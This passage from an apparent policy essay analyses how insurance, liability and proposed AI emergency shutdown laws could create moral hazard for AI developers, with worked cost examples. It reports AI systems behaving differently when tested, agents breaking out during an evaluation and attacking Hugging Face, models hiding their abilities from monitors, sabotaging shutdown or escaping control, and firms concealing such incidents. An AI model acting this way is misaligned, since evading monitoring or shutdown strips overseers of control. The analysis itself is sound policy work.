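In 2024 Trout defended a cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. He would set the cap well above what the developer could pay, so that insurance would cover more than victims could otherwise collect. This protects victims but overlooks the developer's own stake, which disappears if insurance covers everything up to the cap. A large deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, would restore some of that stake. Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap much above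 $200 billion would mainly discourage AI development rather than make it safer. If the risk is as high as the example assumes, some people would want AI development discouraged.

No insurer could easily find $400 billion. The members of a mutual formed by five developers worth $200 billion each would be worth $1 trillion together, but a catastrophe at one would frighten investors in the others, and their value would fall just as the mutual needed their money. A more realistic policy might cover $50 billion. Without a cap, that would modestly raise the reward for halving the risk, from $1 billion to $1.25 billion. The government would also be reluctant to let the industry's only insurer fail, and the mutual might charge too little if it expected a rescue.

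A mutual has some advantages as an inspector, because its members understand the technology and would pay for one another's accidents. Amodei wants developers to give third-party evaluators access similar to an employee's, and those evaluators could provide much of the information the mutual needs. But the members would also be competitors, and they could set conditions that favored themselves and kept newcomers out. Bedoya's worry about a cartel would apply too, and a mutual with real power over its members' safety practices might well need the kind of antitrust permission that Amodei requested.

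### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so critics can reasonably object that any premium would be a guess. If estimates of the risk ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, a fair premium for $400 billion of cover could be from $400 million to $20 billion. An insurer that charged the lower premium might go bankrupt, while the higher one might drive most developers out of business.

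Trout answers that nuclear insurers also lacked records and instead modelled how an accident could unfold. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The risk is 1 in 1,000 if the failures are independent, but close to 1 in 10 if one flaw would defeat all three. Engineers can test pumps and valves to learn which case applies. This is harder with an AI system, particularly one that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Nuclear insurers also had a fixed and fairly low limit on what they could lose.

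The objection matters more for the insurer's solvency than for the developer's incentives. To reward care, an insurer needs to know which developers are safer and roughly by how much, but it doesn't need to get the overall level of risk right. In the example, an insurer that put the risk at 2 percent for a careless developer and 1 percent for a careful one would charge both twice the correct premium, but the careless one would still have a strong reason to improve. Inspectors can probably make some of these comparisons, for instance by checking whether each developer controls its agents' internet access during tests.

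A developer could also fool its insurer. Critics of regulation by insurance, whose evidence Trout summarises, have found insurers that underpriced risk to win customers and encouraged box-ticking. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but a developer could still learn to satisfy its checklist without becoming much safer. The premium would then hardly vary with the developer's actual risk, and the developer's main remaining incentive to be safe would be its own exposure to losses. This is a strong reason to keep a substantial part of the developer's assets at risk under any insurance or indemnity scheme.

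## Proposed emergency powers over AI

Liability and insurance give a developer reasons to prevent a disaster, but neither can stop one that has begun. Since July 2026, lawmakers in Washington and California have proposed letting officials order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. None of the proposals is law as of December 2026. If one passed, it could create a standing AI emergency regime, a permanent law that lets officials declare an AI emergency and use powers over developers that were set out in advance.

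No American official can yet certify an AI emergency the way the Treasury Secretary can certify systemic risk from a bank failure, so any claim about how such a power would change developers' behaviour is a forecast. The bank cases are an imperfect guide because a systemic-risk certification releases money to protect a failed bank's creditors, whereas the AI proposals would mostly let officials give a company orders that cost it money.

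### What officials could find and do

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut the systems down. If officials determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

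An incident would qualify if someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down, or if the system's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage. It would also qualify if the system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended. The last category is so broad that it might cover an AI agent ignoring an instruction while scheduling repairs at a power station, even if no harm resulted.

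The bill is otherwise narrow. The incident must already have happened, and outside structured testing. OpenAI described the hacking of Hugging Face in July as part of "an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, though a company facing a shutdown would presumably argue that it didn't.

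Three other federal bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would let officials act before any harm occurs. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's emergency power is meant to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an independent auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary for a possible emergency order (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

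On 18 November, California's governor published recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers. The governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

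| Proposal | What officials would have to find | What they could then do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Order limits on a system, up to shutdown | Introduced in July |
| SAFE AI Act | A serious and immediate danger | Stop the model | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | No emergency needed, since every advanced model requires approval | Refuse to let the developer release it | Introduced on 3 December |
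| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Issue an emergency order | Introduced in July, since revised |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | Order a shutdown or cap AI self-improvement | Not yet enacted |

The Bureau of AI objects that officials would have to judge under pressure what counts as an "emergency" or a "serious and immediate danger". Defining these terms in law may not settle the matter quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. YRC's loan suggests the risk of relying on a vague finding when a company has a lot to gain from it.

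These powers would also have fewer checks than the systemic risk exception. Under the Kill Switch Act, a single cabinet member would decide after consulting two other officials, without a board vote. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Acting this quickly makes sense if a system is out of control, but it also increases the risk of a mistaken or politically motivated order.

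On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI is "a national emergency". *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that only the president can formally declare one. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Broad concern about AI has not yet led to floor votes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

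### Relying on the state as the last check

A developer that expects officials to stop a dangerous model may spend less on stopping it itself. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance each year of escaping its developer's controls, and an escape would cost the developer $50 billion in damages and lost business. Better monitoring would halve that chance, saving the developer an expected $0.5 billion a year at a cost of $0.3 billion. Now suppose officials gain a shutdown power that stops 60 percent of escapes before they do any harm. If those stopped escapes cost the developer nothing, the monitoring would save it only $0.2 billion a year, which is less than the monitoring costs.

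| Situation | Developer's expected cost per escape | Yearly value of monitoring | Does it buy monitoring? | Yearly chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown power | $50 billion | $0.50 billion | Yes | 1.0% |
| A shutdown costs the developer nothing | $20 billion | $0.20 billion | No | 0.8% |
| A shutdown costs it $10 billion | $26 billion | $0.26 billion | No | 0.8% |
| A shutdown costs it $20 billion | $32 billion | $0.32 billion | Yes | 0.4% |
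| A shutdown costs nothing, and officials stop only 20% of escapes although the developer expects 60% | $20 billion | $0.20 billion | No | 1.6% |

If the developer loses nothing from a shutdown, it stops monitoring, and the new power reduces the chance of harm only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. The last row is the most worrying because a developer that overestimates the officials stops its own monitoring, which leaves the public in more danger than if the power did not exist.

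A costly shutdown has the opposite effect. In this example, the developer keeps its monitoring if each shutdown would cost it more than about $17 billion. That is more than ten months of sales at $19 billion a year, the annualized figure Anthropic reported in March. A suspension of a few weeks would not cost that much unless many customers left for good.

Developers would have little reason to treat the Kill Switch Act as a reliable last check. Officials could not use its emergency power until an incident had occurred, and a company would have up to 15 days to report one. By then, agents of the kind Dario Amodei fears could have done their damage. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, seems more likely to encourage reliance, since managers may assume that a model a government laboratory has passed is safe. The value of that approval would depend heavily on the laboratory's resources.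 The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework in which developers could release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. An unfinished evaluation could reassure a developer's managers even though nobody in government had examined the model thoroughly.

### Immunity for obeying orders

A developer that shuts down a model on official orders may break contracts with thousands of customers. Lawmakers could protect it from the resulting lawsuits. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, is a precedent. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

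In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gives companies a defence against lawsuits but does not oblige the government to cover their losses. Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under government orders had paid to settle claims by veterans, and the Court refused to make the government reimburse them.

Immunity for harm caused by obeying a shutdown order would do little to encourage risk, because victims could still sue over what the model did before the order. Without immunity, a company might hesitate to obey. Immunity for obeying an order to keep a model running would encourage more risk, and a developer might even ask for such an order. Suppose the military depends on a model with a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of doing $30 billion of harm to other people. Fixing the flaw is worth $0.3 billion to a developer that would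 have to pay for the harm, but nothing to a developer with immunity.

The AI Kill Switch Act contains no immunity clause and no provision for compensation, so by itself it would leave liability unchanged. The SAFE AI Act would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Licensing could weaken liability indirectly, because a developer could cite the government's approval as evidence of reasonable care, and a jury might agree. Congress could prevent this by stating that approval is not a defence.

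### Companies that officials can't afford to shut down

Important banks can expect to be rescued, and a shutdown law could lead officials to treat important AI developers leniently. The Kill Switch Act would require officials writing its rules to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is sensible, because a sudden shutdown might do more harm than the incident that prompted it. But it would also make a developer whose models run hospitals and payment systems harder to shut down than one whose models write advertisements, even though the first developer's failures would probably do more damage.

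A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would make this problem worse. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that officials would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and that the court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A developer could therefore strengthen its position in court by making customers more dependent on its model.

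Officials who find a company indispensable might also give it contracts, protect it from competitors or order it to keep operating. None of the current proposals is known to provide money for this, so funding would probably require a separate law, like the one behind YRC's loan. The emergency finding could make that law easier to pass. If officials had told Congress that a shutdown would endanger the power grid, the developer's lenders could cite that statement when asking for a rescue.

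The rules might also protect large companies from competition. A licensing system can favour developers that already have approved models, particularly if evaluators have a long queue. The Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue threshold would spare small companies this burden. Investors could also infer from the threshold roughly which companies the government considers important. But covered companies would have obligations and no promise of help, so coverage should give investors less reason to expect a rescue than the 1984 newspaper list of protected banks did.

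The clearest recent case suggests that a developer's importance does not reliably protect it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Officials were evidently willing to interrupt a leading developer's business, but only briefly, and the models were too new for many customers to depend on them.

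### If every developer takes the same risk

Banks may crowd into the same investments when they expect help only if many fail together. The AI bills do not directly reward developers for taking the same risks, since the Kill Switch Act lets officials act against a single company after a single incident. But officials may find it hard to act when every developer has the same flaw.

Suppose five developers share the market equally. Suspending one flawed model would prevent expected harm of 30 and cost the economy 10, because customers could switch to the other four. If all five models had the same flaw, suspending them all would prevent harm of 150 but cost 200, because customers would have nowhere to go. Officials would suspend a single flawed model but not all five. They could suspend only one or two of the five, but that would look arbitrary. A developer considering a risky training method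 would therefore be safer from a shutdown if its rivals had adopted it too.

This is speculative, and developers have stronger reasons to copy one another, such as shared research and competition. A rule that applied to all developers in advance would remove much of the problem. California's proposed power to cap AI self-improvement could work this way, because a developer would gain nothing by waiting for others to adopt the same prohibited method. The cost of a general suspension would also fall if customers could return to earlier, safer versions of the models. If they could do so at a cost of 50, officials in the example would suspend all five.

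### Care or concealment

The main argument against the whole forecast is that a shutdown would hurt the company's owners, who would lose sales during the suspension and some customers for good. An emergency power might therefore make developers more careful, unlike a guarantee for bank creditors, which removes a cost from the bank.

This works only if careful developers are less likely to face an order. The June controls are a poor example of this. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the department acted after another company apparently told it about a weakness in the models' safeguards, and before the government's own classified testing process could begin. The Brennan Center thinks this made the administration's approach even less predictable. If developers can't tell what will provoke an order, they may spend more on lobbying and less on safety.

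A developer can also avoid a shutdown by hiding the evidence that would justify one. If a company concealed a reportable incident for a year before officials discovered it, the maximum penalty for late reporting under the Kill Switch Act would be $2 million for each of the 350 days after the deadline, or $700 million. A one-month suspension of all its models would cost a developer with annual sales of $19 billion almost $1.6 billion in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, and an order might cover only one model. But a company that hides an incident might never pay a penalty, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The risk of lawsuits if the hidden fault later hurt someone would strengthen the deterrent.

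The bill does give companies some reason to report. Officials would have to consider voluntary disclosure when they set a penalty. They would also have to keep the company's nonpublic information out of public records, so a report would not immediately alert its competitors. But this secrecy would also prevent lenders, insurers and customers from using the reports to judge which developers were taking more risk.

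The exclusion for structured testing involves a similar trade-off. A developer can test its model harshly without triggering the emergency power, so it has less reason to avoid difficult tests. But if a model sabotages its own shutdown during a test, the bill would not require the developer to tell anyone. The revised FRONTIER Act would cover more events and add civil penalties for near misses, according to the Bureau of AI. Those penalties could lead developers to prevent more near misses, or just to record fewer of them.

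There is already some reason to doubt that developers are open about incidents. In September a coalition including the AI policy group ARI told senators that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" (ARI 2026). The coalition was arguing for stricter laws, and its letter does not establish why companies were less than open. No federal shutdown law existed, so they may have been protecting their reputations. Outsiders can expose some problems. Hugging Face announced in July that an AI agent had attacked it, and Amazon researchers found the weakness that led to the June controls. But an incident confined to a developer's own computers would have no outside victim to report it.

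### Duties that apply before an emergency

A developer can rely less on the state if the law also requires it to take specific precautions. The Kill Switch Act is fairly weak by this measure. It would make companies keep a working shutdown mechanism and report incidents, but it would not set a standard for how they train or test a model. Ignoring an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $20 million a day, more than the penalty for other violations. A developer with $19 billion in annual sales takes in about $52 million a day, so paying the fine could in theory cost it less than obeying. In practice, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

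The SAFE AI Act contains more of these duties. Besides liability to third parties, it would require safety frameworks and put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure, and the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power attached. The largest developers would have to hire an independent organisation that could inspect their records at any time. These inspections could discourage concealment better than a fine, provided the inspectors do not depend on pleasing the company that pays them.

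*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators discussed a draft in September that would have combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, while overriding state laws. Combining the duty with the power could reduce moral hazard, because a developer that relied on officials could still be at fault for neglecting its own precautions. Overriding state laws could cancel some of that benefit.

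California, New York and Illinois have already enacted some of those state laws, with rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, large developers must publish a safety framework, and companies and the public can report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California (2025). These laws make it harder for a developer to neglect safety unnoticed, but a published framework may still be a poor one.

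### How developers have behaved so far

If developers expected the government to catch their mistakes, they might cut their own safety commitments and say that safety was the state's job. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, but it cited competition as the reason in its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company could hold that view without expecting the government to intervene.

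On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. A developer content to leave safety to officials would have had little reason to wait. But the delay was short, and Anthropic may also have hoped to influence Congress or reassure its critics.

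Some developers do want the state to play a larger part. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They were asking for help with a problem that no company can solve alone. The request would be evidence of moral hazard only if companies, while waiting for an answer, neglected precautions they could take themselves.

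Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

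A company that saw a shutdown power as protection with no downside would be unlikely to try to make it so difficult to use. Hashim quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more worried that the government will act against the company than that the government can't restrain the industry as a whole. The June controls gave Anthropic grounds for that worry. The draft is therefore evidence that at least one developer expects emergency powers to harm it. It also shows how a developer might respond, by weakening the law instead of improving its own safeguards.

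All this evidence comes from a period when no emergency regime existed, and much of it from one company. It can't show how developers would behave after officials had used such a power several times. Researchers could eventually compare safety spending at companies just above and just below a threshold such as $500 million in revenue, though few companies are likely to be near it.

### Reducing the risk of moral hazard

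Congress could begin by keeping financial aid separate from the power to shut a model down. The Kill Switch Act has the advantage of offering no aid. If the same officials could issue orders and hand out money, a developer would have reason to bargain over how readily it obeyed. A long shutdown might bankrupt a developer, and its lenders would then argue that the government had caused their losses. Different officials should decide on aid, under a law with its own test, so that finding a model dangerous does not imply that its developer deserves support. Compensation for orders that later prove unjustified would be a reasonable exception, although it could make officials slower to act.

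Any aid should come with conditions on owners and managers, because they choose how much risk to take. Shareholders could lose their stake before the government covered other losses, as almost all of Continental Illinois's shareholders did. Managers could forfeit several years of deferred pay if officials had to shut down a model after the company ignored its own safety rules, and they could lose more for hiding a fault than for reporting it. Congress would need to set these terms beforehand, since officials who negotiate during an emergency may accept weaker terms, as they did with YRC.

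Developers could also pay in advance for the officials who would supervise and, if necessary, stop their models. The fee, like an insurance premium, should depend on each developer's safeguards. In the earlier example, where a shutdown cost the developer nothing, monitoring cost $0.3 billion a year but was worth only $0.2 billion to the developer. If the annual fee were $0.15 billion lower for developers with good monitoring, monitoring would be worth $0.35 billion and the developer would buy it. Officials would need to check that the monitoring worked, for instance with an unannounced shutdown drill. Otherwise, developers would learn to get the discount while spending little on monitoring.

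The government also needs a way to manage without a failed or suspended supplier. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider moving essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of a model, but it would not require them to arrange one. The government could require agencies and critical businesses to keep a second supplier and practise switching to it. The Bureau of AI advises companies to document what would stop working if they disabled a system, and to run a live drill where possible. Such preparation would make both the threat of a shutdown and a refusal to rescue a supplier more believable. A second supplier would be little use if its model had the same flaw, so the most important services would also need a way to run temporarily without either supplier.
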